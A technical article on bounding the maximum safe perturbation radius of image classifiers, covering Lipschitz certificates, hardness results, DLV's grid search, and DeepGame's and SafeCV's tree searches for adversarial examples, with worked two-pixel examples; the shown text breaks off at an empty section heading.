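# Bounding the safe perturbation radius of image classifiers by tree search, and how attention networks compare with convolutional ones

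## The maximum safe radius and what it means to bound it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, for example one of the 43 traffic signs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. A slight change to a correctly classified picture, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make them misclassify it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The maximum safe radius (MSR) of a classifier at a given picture is the distance from that picture to its nearest adversarial example. Any change smaller than this radius leaves the predicted class the same.

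Nobody can compute the maximum safe radius exactly for networks of practical size, so the aim is to bound it from above and below. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) does this by searching a tree of small pixel changes with a tool called DeepGame. The guarantees depend on the assumption that there is a limit to how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, which needs to be re-examined when the network contains attention layers.

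### Images, confidences and distances

An image of w × h pixels with ch colour channels is a list of n = w·h·ch numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This makes it a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, with one input dimension per number. A 24 × 24 colour image has 1,728 input dimensions, and a 224 × 224 one, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has 150,528. For an image x, the network computes a confidence f_c(x) for each class c. The confidences add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest confidence.

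How far an altered picture x′ lies from x depends on the measure. The L₁ distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all input dimensions. The L₂, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest absolute change. L₀ is the number of dimensions that changed. Wu (2020) points out in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that L₀ is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

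The choice of norm matters. Shifting all 1,728 dimensions of a small colour image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L₂ distance of 0.416, an L₁ distance of 17.28 and an L₀ distance of 1,728. Changing a single dimension by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 under L₁, L₂ and L∞, and 1 under L₀. A radius is therefore meaningless unless its norm is stated, and an image that is safe against small changes to every dimension can still be vulnerable to a large change in one.

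Fix a norm, a picture x and a target class c other than the predicted one. The targeted MSR is

MSR(x, c) = min ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ in [0,1]ⁿ that the network puts in class c.

The untargeted MSR is the smallest of the targeted radii over all the wrong classes, so it can never exceed any of them. Wu and colleagues also limit their search to a distance d. If no adversarial example lies within d, they learn only that the radius exceeds d.

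Wu's thesis first defines an adversarial example as a picture to which a person would still give the original label, then replaces the person's judgement with a distance because an algorithm cannot consult a person. Far enough from a handwritten 3, some pictures are real 8s, but the formula above still counts them as adversarial. The MSR is also a property of one picture, so describing a whole network requires averaging over a test set.

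A classifier small enough to solve by hand makes all this concrete. Let a picture consist of two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let there be two classes, A and B, with

f_A(x) = σ(4(1.15 − x₁ − x₂)) and f_B(x) = 1 − f_A(x),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dark pictures fall in A and bright ones in B. The border is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.15, where the two confidences tie, and class B begins just past it. The picture (0.3, 0.4) has a confidence of σ(1.8) = 0.858 in A. Its pixels add up to 0.7, so the total has to rise by 0.45 before the class changes. The shortest Euclidean route runs at right angles to the border, raises both pixels by 0.225 and has length 0.45/√2 = 0.318. That is the exact L₂ MSR. In L₁ it is 0.45 and in L∞ it is 0.225, and under L₀ a single pixel is enough.

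### Why the two bounds differ in kind

One picture that the network puts in a different class is enough to prove an upper bound. The network puts (0.6, 0.6) in class B, and this point lies 0.361 from (0.3, 0.4), so the MSR is at most 0.361. Anyone can check this by running the network once and measuring the distance. Wu and colleagues give a real example in which a change of Euclidean length 0.88 switches a traffic-sign network's output from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". The MSR of the original picture is therefore at most 0.88, though it could be far less.

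A lower bound of r applies to every picture within distance r, and there are infinitely many of them. Even the pictures that a file can store are too numerous to run through the network one by one. If each of 1,728 dimensions can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are already 3¹⁷²⁸ pictures, or roughly 10⁸²⁴. Proving a lower bound therefore requires an argument that covers whole regions at once.

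*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives an idea of how much longer it can take to prove a radius safe than to find an adversarial input. For a given radius, the Reluplex solver either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues ran it on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units, at five inputs and five L∞ radii. At one input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds, but needed 609 seconds to prove that there was none within 0.025. The maximum safe radius at that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and bisection would narrow the range. At another input, the proof time rose from 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 to about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

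A failed attack does not establish a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Suppose an attacker tries to flip (0.3, 0.4) by raising one pixel at a time by 0.4. The results, (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8), both add up to 1.1 and stay in class A. Both attempts fail at distance 0.4, although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.318 in a direction the attacker didn't try. In thousands of dimensions, there are far more directions to miss. According to Wu's thesis, the researchers who first described these "blind spots" held that optimisation finds them readily, while random sampling around an image is inefficient. Ten thousand random perturbations without a misclassification are therefore weak evidence of safety at best. Katz and colleagues similarly object that methods that check a finite set of points give valid results only if those points represent everything in between.

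*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls a verification method sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A method is anytime if it can be stopped at any point. DeepGame is an anytime method because its upper bound falls and its lower bound rises as it runs, leaving only the gap between them undecided. Kwiatkowska and Zhang therefore class this kind of search as incomplete. With bounds of 0.253 and 0.361 on the two-pixel picture, for example, the search can establish that the picture is safe within 0.2 and not safe within 0.4. For 0.3 it must answer "unknown", although the exact radius is 0.318.

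### A certificate from a single evaluation

The lower figure of 0.253 comes from the simplest region-covering argument there is, which uses a limit on how steeply the confidences can rise and fall. A number K_c is a Lipschitz constant for class c if, for any two pictures x and x′,

|f_c(x′) − f_c(x)| ≤ K_c · ‖x′ − x‖.

Moving a distance r can then change the confidence in c by at most K_c·r. Any number larger than a valid constant is also valid, and the smallest valid one is the best Lipschitz constant. Its value depends on the norm. Fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax layers all have finite constants. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid constant for the whole network, though it is often much larger than the best one.

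The other ingredient is the confidence margin g(x), the confidence in the predicted class minus the confidence in the runner-up. Say the prediction is A, and move to any picture x′ at distance r. The confidence in A has fallen by at most K_A·r. The confidence in some other class c has risen by at most K_c·r, and it started at least g(x) below. So

f_A(x′) − f_c(x′) ≥ g(x) − (K_A + K_c)·r.

As long as the right-hand side is positive, c cannot have overtaken A. The class with the largest constant sets the limit, which gives

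MSR(x) ≥ g(x) / max (K_A + K_c), the maximum running over all classes c other than A.

One evaluation of the network therefore certifies every image in a ball, provided the constants are right. Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to decide how finely to space a grid of test images.

In the two-pixel classifier, σ(4t) climbs at a rate of at most 1, and moving at right angles to the border changes x₁ + x₂ by √2 per unit of Euclidean distance. The best L₂ constant is therefore √2 for each class. The margin at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.858 − 0.142 = 0.716, and the certificate is 0.716/(2√2) = 0.253. The same calculation works in the other norms:

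| Norm | Exact MSR | Best Lipschitz constant, each class | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.450 | 1 | 0.358 |
| L₂ | 0.318 | √2 | 0.253 |
| L∞ | 0.225 | 2 | 0.179 |

The certificate reaches about four fifths of the exact radius in every row. It falls short because it is calculated as if the slope were at its steepest all the way to the border, while the actual L₂ slope is 0.689 at (0.3, 0.4) and reaches √2 at the border. The gap can be wider for pictures farther from the border, because a margin can never exceed 1 and a single evaluation of this classifier can therefore never certify more than 1/(2√2) = 0.354. For example, the black picture (0, 0) has an exact radius of 0.813 and a certificate of 0.347.

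The table has no row for L₀, and Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to it. Under L₀, changing a single dimension counts as a distance of 1, however large or small the change, so a bound on slope is of little use.

Estimating a Lipschitz constant from samples is risky because an underestimate can make the certificate false, while an overestimate only makes the certified radius smaller. For example, if we took the slope at (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.689, as the steepest slope anywhere, the formula would give a safe radius of 0.520, even though the border is at 0.318. Wu's thesis notes a soundness problem of this sort in CLEVER, which samples gradients around a picture and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones. CLEVER's output is a useful estimate of a lower bound, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

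### How hard the exact problem is

The hardness results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network is piecewise linear. Once we know which units are active (z positive), the remaining problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300-unit aircraft network.

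Katz and colleagues first argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid this in general. They consider the problem of deciding whether some input within given linear limits can produce an output within given linear limits, and they translate 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem of deciding whether every clause in a list can be made true at once, where each clause offers three alternatives and is true if at least one of them is. For a clause whose alternatives have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ (1 for true, 0 for false), a single ReLU computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all m clauses can reach m only if the whole list is satisfiable. A fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short, easily checked proofs.

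Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the proof by Katz and colleagues. The proof verifies a yes-answer by guessing an input and running the network on it, but doesn't show that the guessed numbers can be short enough to write down. Its step from true-or-false values to real-valued inputs is also faulty. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a textbook version of the hardness result for networks in which every layer but the last consists of ReLUs, and adds that the problem reduces to linear programming when all units are linear.

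Verification remains hard in the worst case even when the inputs are restricted to a small ball around a picture. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer and one output stays below a threshold throughout a region is coNP-hard for every region that contains an open set, which includes any L₁, L₂ or L∞ ball of positive radius. The proof uses networks whose output, measured from its value at the ball's centre, grows in proportion to the distance from the centre in each direction, so a violation anywhere in space has a scaled-down copy inside the ball. The "co" in coNP reflects an asymmetry between the two bounds. A violating input is a short proof that a network does not stay below the threshold, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every network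 that does.

Having few input dimensions does not make the problem easy either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study networks with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d input dimensions. Listing all the linear pieces takes time of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), and they prove that this running time is essentially the best possible if 3-SAT requires exponential time, as most theorists believe. They also show that computing the best Lipschitz constant is NP-hard with a single hidden layer, and that approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard with two or more. The certificate above is therefore quick to compute only because it works with any overestimate of K.

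These are worst-case results, and Reluplex settled most of its queries about the aircraft networks. Still, the worst-case running time of methods that encode a network's weights grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, which is in the millions for large image classifiers, according to Wu's thesis. The running time of a search over inputs is instead exponential in the number of input dimensions, which is often smaller. Such a search needs only the network's outputs and a valid Lipschitz constant, regardless of the network's layer types.

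## Replacing all possible images by a finite grid

To search over inputs, a program needs a finite set of them. Image files provide one, because each colour channel of each pixel usually takes one of 256 brightness levels. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) used this fact to justify DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that replaces the region around a picture with finitely many points and searches them all. DeepGame, which shares several authors with DLV, also uses a grid, with a Lipschitz constant to account for images between the grid points.

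### DLV's exhaustive search

The user gives DLV a region around a picture, within which the class should not change, and a set of manipulations, such as raising or lowering chosen dimensions by a fixed amount. DLV applies manipulations one after another until they lead out of the region. It reports that the picture is safe if it has tried every permitted sequence, the boxes spanned by the individual steps cover the region, and no step has changed the class.

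DLV checks the class only at the ends of each step, so it can miss a class that occurs only in between. Huang and colleagues therefore prove that the result extends to the whole region only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no point inside a step belongs to a class found at neither end. They concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DLV as always complete, but sound only when its search tree is minimal.

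Huang and colleagues show how a grid can miss a class boundary, using a small network that separates points above a curve from points below it. The network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and classifies more than 99% of points correctly. They took the point (3.59, 1.11), allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1, and used a step of 1, which gives a grid of nine points. The curve runs through this region, but all nine points belong to the same class, so a search of the input layer alone would report the point as safe.

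DLV addresses this by repeating the search in the hidden layers. It maps the region into the next layer, ensuring that the new region covers the old one, and chooses manipulations there that can reproduce the earlier ones in smaller steps. It does both with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. In the example, DLV picked two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, varied their values, mapped the results back to the input and found the class change. However, the exact refinement between layers tended to produce steps so small that the search became impractical, so Huang and colleagues replaced it with an approximate one.

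For image classifiers, DLV also restricts which dimensions it changes. It selects those whose values are farthest from the layer's average and divides them into groups that it treats as independent. If the groups have d₁, …, d_m dimensions, this replaces one problem of size 2^(d₁+…+d_m) with m problems of sizes 2^(d₁), …, 2^(d_m). On a network for handwritten digits, DLV worked in the first hidden layer, which has 21,632 dimensions, and let each selected value stay the same or move up or down by 1. With up to 150 dimensions selected, it found a class change for most pictures within 100 changed dimensions. With up to 40, it searched all the layers and reported pictures as safe. Without the independence assumption, the search would not have finished, because 40 dimensions with three values each have 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations.

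DLV can run on very large networks because of these restrictions. On VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, it changed the classification of an image from street sign to bird house by altering 6,346 of the 3.2 million dimensions of the second layer. For another street sign, it reported that changes to 20,000 dimensions (0.6% of that layer) were safe, but this result does not cover changes to the other 99.4%.

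DLV's adversarial examples do not depend on these assumptions. Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two other attacks on 500 handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to pick a few pixels to change. At their most successful settings, all three methods fooled the network on at least 97% of the digits. The average Euclidean distance from the original image was 0.11 for JSMA, 0.27 for DLV and 0.32 for FGSM.

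*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes discretisation as most useful for networks with relatively few input dimensions, because the number of states can explode on larger ones. DeepGame has the same problem, but it searches only the input layer and replaces the minimality assumption with a condition on slopes that a program can, in principle, check.

### Atomic manipulations and the grid

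Wu and colleagues fix a grid step τ between 0 and 1. An atomic manipulation changes only one input dimension, by adding or subtracting τ. Values that would fall below 0 or above 1 are set to 0 or 1, respectively. An image with n input dimensions therefore has at most 2n images one manipulation away. Any larger change in multiples of τ is a sequence of atomic manipulations, and their order doesn't affect the resulting image.

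The τ-grid around x consists of all images within the search distance d that differ from x by a whole multiple of τ in every dimension. The finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) is the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example on this grid. If the grid contains none, Wu and colleagues set the FMSR to a value just above d, as they do for the MSR when no adversarial example lies within d.

Clipping at 0 and 1 means the search can visit images that the definition of the grid leaves out. For example, a pixel at 0.93 that moves up by 0.1 stops at 1, and the next move down takes it to 0.9, which is not a whole multiple of 0.1 away from 0.93. The grid should include the clipped values, because otherwise an image with this pixel at 1 would be 0.07 from the nearest grid value, which is more than half a step.

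The inequality MSR ≤ FMSR holds for any network, because every adversarial example on the grid is also in the full cube [0,1]ⁿ, and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the minimum over a subset. So any adversarial example the search finds gives a valid upper bound on MSR, whatever the grid step.

The two-pixel classifier has its border at x₁ + x₂ = 1.15. If τ = 0.1 and we start again from (0.3, 0.4), each upward move raises the sum of the pixels by 0.1. Four moves bring the sum to 1.1, which is still in class A, and a fifth brings it to 1.2, which is in class B. The Euclidean distance is 0.5 if all five moves go to one pixel, 0.412 if they are split four and one, and 0.361 if they are split three and two. The L₂ FMSR is therefore 0.361, compared with an exact MSR of 0.318.

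### From the grid to the images in between

A lower bound has to cover the images between the grid points. Take any image and round each dimension to the nearest grid value. No dimension moves by more than τ/2, so the L_k distance between the image and the rounded one is at most (n(τ/2)^k)^(1/k). This is half of

D(k,τ) = (nτ^k)^(1/k),

which is nτ for L₁, √n·τ for L₂ and τ for L∞. Balls of radius ½D around the grid points therefore cover every image. Wu and colleagues state this as a lemma, though they use only the grid points within distance d of x, which can leave small gaps at the rim. With two pixels, τ = 0.1 and d = 0.1 under L₂, for example, an image at distance 0.1 along the diagonal is 0.077 from the nearest permitted grid point, while ½D is 0.071. Including the grid points up to d + ½D closes the gaps.

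Next, Wu and colleagues call a grid point a misclassification aggregator if it is misclassified whenever any image in the ball of radius ½D around it is misclassified. So if an aggregator is classified correctly, every image in its ball is too.

Suppose every grid point is a misclassification aggregator, and let x′ be the nearest adversarial example, at distance MSR from x. Then x′ lies in the ball around some grid point y. Since x′ is misclassified, y is too, and y is at most ½D farther from x than x′ is. The FMSR is therefore at most MSR + ½D.

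What remains is to make sure that the grid points really are aggregators, and this is where the Lipschitz constants come in. Write S for the largest sum of two class constants, one for the class that the network predicts at y and one for any other class. The one-evaluation certificate shows that the class cannot change within g(y)/S of y, where g(y) is the confidence margin. If this distance is at least ½D, the certificate covers the whole ball. This gives Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues: if

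D(k,τ) ≤ 2g(y)/S at every grid point y,

then

FMSR − ½D ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR.

The theorem turns an infinite problem into a finite one with a known error, but the error can be large because D grows with the number of dimensions under L₁ and L₂. The traffic-sign network in Wu's thesis takes 48 × 48 colour images, which have 6,912 dimensions. With τ = 0.1, ½D is 4.16 in Euclidean distance. The adversarial change to the "go right or straight" sign has length 0.88. If an image's FMSR were that size, the lower end of the interval would be −3.28, which is uninformative because a distance cannot be negative. With τ = 1/255, a single brightness level, ½D is still 0.163.

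At that step, however, the grid around an ordinary 8-bit image contains every image that can be stored in the same format. If only those images matter, the FMSR is exact and no Lipschitz constant is needed. Huang and colleagues justify discretisation in this setting. Their justification no longer applies if the network receives images with values between the brightness levels, for instance after resizing.

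### When the condition fails

In the two-pixel classifier, the condition fails at the grid points on either side of the border. At (0.5, 0.6), for example, the pixels add up to 1.1, and the margin is only 0.0997. The largest D that the condition allows there is 0.070 under L₂, while the actual D is 0.141. The other norms give similar results:

| Norm | Allowed D at sum 1.1 | Actual D | FMSR | FMSR − ½D | Exact MSR |
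|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| L₂ | 0.070 | 0.141 | 0.361 | 0.290 | 0.318 |
| L∞ | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.225 |

The interval from FMSR − ½D to FMSR happens to contain the exact radius anyway in L₁ and L₂, but not in L∞. There, FMSR − ½D gives a supposed safe radius of 0.250, but there are adversarial examples just beyond 0.225. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition isn't met, but it shows that FMSR − ½D can be wrong as a lower bound if nobody has checked the condition.

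A finer grid doesn't help, because the grid points beside the border move closer to it and their margins shrink along with the step. With τ = 0.02, the sum of the pixels goes from 1.14 to 1.16 as it crosses the border. The L₂ condition then allows a D of 0.014, but the actual D is 0.028, still twice as large. In L∞, the FMSR is 0.24 and the supposed lower bound is 0.23, which is still above 0.225.

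### Why the condition excludes adversarial examples

The failure extends beyond this classifier because the definitions imply that, exact ties aside, the condition of Theorem 1 can hold only if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples. Wu's thesis repeats the theorem with the same condition at every grid point.

Suppose the condition holds everywhere on the grid, and let y and z be two grid points one atomic manipulation apart. By the one-evaluation certificate, every image less than ½D from y has y's class, and every image less than ½D from z has z's class. The image halfway between y and z is τ/2 from each. Under L₁ and L₂, D is greater than τ in two or more dimensions, so the halfway image is less than ½D from both points. It has only one class, so y and z must have the same class.

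A sequence of atomic manipulations leads from x to each grid point in the neighbourhood, moving one dimension at a time towards its final value without leaving the neighbourhood. Each manipulation preserves the class, so every grid point has the same class as x. The balls around the grid points cover the neighbourhood, so every image in it also has the class of x. The only possible exception is the exact centre of a grid cell, which is ½D from every corner of the cell, so two confidences could tie there.

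Under L∞, the balls are cubes of side τ that share faces but do not overlap. If neighbouring grid points have different classes, every image on the face between them lies exactly ½D from both, so the two classes must tie for the highest confidence over the entire face. There is no reason to expect a trained network with real-valued weights to meet this requirement.

Theorem 1 therefore gives no error bound for the FMSR when there is an adversarial example within d, because its condition fails. When the condition holds, the FMSR and the MSR are both greater than d, so there is no finite radius to estimate. The inequality is true in either case, but the useful conclusion is that the neighbourhood is safe.

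### Checking only the correctly classified grid points

The proof seems to leave room for a repair. A misclassified grid point is automatically a misclassification aggregator, since it already has the property that a misclassified neighbour would require of it. We could therefore impose the slope condition only on grid points that the network classifies correctly. The argument that FMSR ≤ MSR + ½D still works, at least for the untargeted radius. (For a particular target class, the grid point near x′ might belong to some third class.)

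The repaired condition can hold when an adversarial example exists, but it rarely does. Suppose the grid contains a misclassified point, and follow a sequence of atomic manipulations from x towards it. Some move goes from a correctly classified point u to a misclassified point v. That move has length τ in every norm considered here, so it can reduce the margin by at most Sτ. The margin must fall from g(u) to zero or below, so g(u) ≤ Sτ. The repaired condition requires D ≤ 2g(u)/S at u, so D ≤ 2τ.

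The repair can work only if D is at most 2τ. Under L₁, D is nτ, so the repair is limited to one or two dimensions. Under L₂, D is √n·τ, which allows up to four. For a 24 × 24 colour image, D is 1,728τ under L₁ and 41.6τ under L₂. For images of any realistic size, even the repaired condition can therefore hold under these two norms only if every grid point is correctly classified, and in that case the whole neighbourhood is safe.

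Under L∞, D equals τ, so the repair has a real chance. Consider a classifier that ignores every pixel but one, with

f_A(x) = σ(4(0.59 − x₁)) and f_B(x) = 1 − f_A(x),

and start from x₁ = 0.3 with τ = 0.1. The last grid value in class A is 0.5, where the margin is 0.178. Each class has an L∞ constant of 1, so the condition allows a D of up to 0.178, and the actual D is 0.1. The repaired condition holds. The FMSR is 0.3, the lower bound is 0.25, and the exact MSR of 0.29 lies between them. The original condition fails here, because at x₁ = 0.6, just past the border, it allows a D of only 0.02.

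Even in this favourable case, the result depends on where the border falls. If it were at 0.53 instead of 0.59, the margin at 0.5 would be only 0.06 and the repaired condition would fail too. More generally, the condition requires that changing one dimension by τ lowers the margin by at least ½Sτ, which is half the largest drop the constants permit when all n dimensions change by τ at once. A network that bases its decision on many pixels is unlikely to satisfy this. Even the two-pixel classifier fails, because both pixels influence the margin equally.

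### What the grid can still certify

The grid is still useful for proving lower bounds smaller than the MSR. Suppose a grid covers the ball of radius r around x. If every grid point satisfies the slope condition and has the same class as x, the whole ball is safe and r is a lower bound. This argument does not require the FMSR.

For the two-pixel classifier, this improves on the 0.253 that a single evaluation can certify under L₂. The following grid steps are small enough for the radii shown, counting the extra grid points needed to cover the rim:

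| Radius to certify | Sufficient grid step | Approximate number of grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.270 | 0.034 | 235 |
| 0.300 | 0.0128 | 1,800 |
| 0.310 | 0.0057 | 9,500 |
| 0.317 | 0.0008 | 490,000 |

The certified radius can come as close as we like to the exact radius of 0.318, but the computation required grows quickly. The margin at the outermost grid points shrinks as they approach the border, and the grid step has to shrink with it. Halving the step multiplies the number of grid points in a given ball by about four with two pixels, and by 2¹⁷²⁸, or about 10⁵²⁰, with 1,728 dimensions.

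A uniform grid also wastes computation, because the smallest margin anywhere in the ball determines the grid step for every point. Points near the centre of the ball have large margins and could each certify a much larger region, but they have to be as closely spaced as the points near the border.

The certificate also depends on the Lipschitz constants being valid. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tight constants are hard to estimate, and choose to fix τ and assume that some constant exists. However, to show that a particular τ is small enough, one has to know an upper bound on the true constant and compare it with the margins.

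### How large the grid is

Under L∞, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, each dimension can take 2⌊d/τ⌋ + 1 values, where ⌊d/τ⌋ is the number of whole steps that fit into the search distance d. With n dimensions, the grid has (2⌊d/τ⌋ + 1)ⁿ points. When d = 3τ, this is 49 points for two pixels and 7¹⁷²⁸, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁰, for 1,728 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues describe the time needed to solve the problem on the grid as polynomial in d/τ and exponential in n, but the polynomial has degree n, so this is less encouraging than it sounds. With the margins fixed, the total number of grid points also grows roughly as the nth power of the Lipschitz constant. If the constant doubles, the step has to halve, which multiplies the number of points by about 2ⁿ. Wu's thesis describes the number of grid points as proportional to the constant, but this is true only along each dimension.

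Under L₁, the grid is much smaller for the same number of steps, because all the changes count towards a single limit. In 1,728 dimensions, there are 3,457 grid points within one step of the original image, about 6 million within two steps and 6.9 billion within three. An ordinary computer can exhaustively check one or two steps, but with τ = 0.1, two steps can change only the value of one colour channel in one pixel by 0.2, or two such values by 0.1 each.

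A search tree can be larger still, because it has a separate branch for each order in which the same moves could be made. Twenty changes to twenty different dimensions produce one image, but they can be made in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the longest path allowed has length h, the tree has on the order of nʰ nodes. Wu and colleagues estimate this at roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as traffic signs and handwritten digits, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet photographs. They therefore expand only part of the tree, using Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound and A* search for the lower one.

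## Upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search

DeepGame's upper bound on the maximum safe radius gets tighter as it finds adversarial examples closer to the original image. To find them, it treats choosing pixel changes as a game, which it plays repeatedly from the original image. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method from game-playing programs that estimates the value of a move by finishing the game at random and averaging the results.

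### The two-player game

DeepGame first divides the input dimensions into disjoint groups called features. On each turn, Player I picks a feature, and Player II picks one dimension in it and raises or lowers it by the grid step τ. Play ends when the network puts the image in the target class, or in any wrong class if there is no target. It also ends when the image is farther than d from the original. The score is the distance between the final image and the original.

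Both players are parts of the same program, and to find the MSR they cooperate to minimize the score. Wu and colleagues prove that perfect play gives exactly the FMSR, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the τ-grid. This holds because the players can reach every image on the grid, and the score depends only on where play ends.

The division into features therefore has no effect on the best possible score, but it affects how the search divides its time. A 24 × 24 colour image offers 3,456 moves, two for each dimension. With ten features of equal size, Player I chooses one of the ten and Player II then chooses from about 346 moves. The program can collect results for a whole feature and identify it as promising long before it has tried every dimension in it.

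The rules allow a play to raise and lower the same dimension forever without reaching a point where it can stop, although Wu and colleagues say that every endless play reaches one. This hardly matters for a single play, because random players eventually break out of such a loop. But the tree of all possible plays is infinite unless the program limits their length or forbids reversals.

### Two ways of forming features

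DeepGame's first method ranks the dimensions by saliency, which here means how much the network's output changes when each one changes. It then divides the ranking into groups, from the most influential dimensions in Feature 1 to the least influential in the last feature. The ranking requires querying the network, and testing the dimensions one at a time takes at least 1,728 evaluations for a 24 × 24 colour image before the search can begin. Wu and colleagues call this approach "grey-box". On a picture of a ship, the most influential groups roughly traced the ship's silhouette.

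The second method uses the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an older computer-vision algorithm that uses only the image and not the network, so its features are the same for every classifier. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and finds points that are lighter or darker than all their neighbours, both in the image and at the adjacent levels of blur. It then halves the image's resolution and repeats these steps to find larger structures. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the point appears across scales.

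Saliency groups should help the search more if the network relies on parts of the image that a person would ignore, since SIFT cannot find those parts. But saliency describes how the network responds to changes in the original image, and the ranking can shift after several changes. An adversarial example that the search finds is equally valid with either method.

### The SIFT-guided tester

The game and the use of SIFT come from an earlier tool, SafeCV, which Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) presented in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. SafeCV places a two-dimensional bell curve over each keypoint, whose width matches the keypoint's size, and weights it by the keypoint's share of the total response strength. Together, the curves form a probability distribution over all the pixels that is highest near strong keypoints. The search starts from this distribution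 and adjusts it as results come in. Wicker and colleagues say that a random starting distribution would also work, but more slowly.

In SafeCV, Player I always tries to find a close adversarial example, while Player II can cooperate, resist, or act as "nature", drawing a pixel from the distribution and picking the direction of the change at random. In the experiments, Player II cooperated, except in the play-outs that estimated the value of each move, where it acted as nature.

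The moves in these experiments were also much coarser than DeepGame's. Each move changed all three colour channels of a pixel, setting them to the minimum or maximum instead of shifting them by τ. Wicker and colleagues gave SafeCV one minute per image on 1,000 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They compared its average L₀ distance with published figures for attacks that use the network's internals, namely the optimisation-based attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW) and two improved variants of JSMA.

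| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

Wicker and colleagues conclude that SafeCV beats JSMA but not CW. The MNIST figures support this, but on CIFAR-10 CW's figure is in pixels and the others are in dimensions. A pixel has three dimensions, so CW's 5.8 pixels could be anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 dimensions, a range that includes SafeCV's 9.

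Larger images needed more changes. Wicker and colleagues show four ImageNet photographs, each of about 50,000 pixels, that VGG16 misclassified after the search made between 113 and 287 pixel changes. They also printed an altered photograph of a traffic light that had fooled YOLO, an object detector, and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO still mistook the lights for ovens, television screens or microwaves. They were responding to a claim that adversarial examples lose their effect once a camera moves, and one print is enough to show that this is not always true.

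DeepGame always starts again from the original image, whereas SafeCV commits to a first move after a fixed amount of searching and continues from there. SafeCV picks the move with the best average reward, where the reward is 1 divided by the distance. This can lead it away from the best region. Suppose four play-outs from one move end at distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9, and four from another all end at 2.5. The average rewards are 0.33 and 0.40, so SafeCV takes the second move and stops exploring the branch that contained the example at distance 1.

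The earlier safety guarantee was also weaker than it appeared, because it relied on balls of L₁ radius τ/2 around the grid points covering the whole neighbourhood. These balls leave gaps even in two dimensions, where the centre of a grid cell is at L₁ distance τ from every corner. DeepGame's formula for D corrects this by making the radius grow with the number of dimensions.

A second problem is that the guarantee requires τ to be at most 2ℓ/K, where K is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that accompanies any change of class. Two images on either side of a class border can have almost identical confidences, so for any continuous network that uses more than one class, ℓ is zero and no positive τ meets the requirement. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but few of these lie right next to a border, so the estimate would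 normally be too high.

### One pixel on a traffic light

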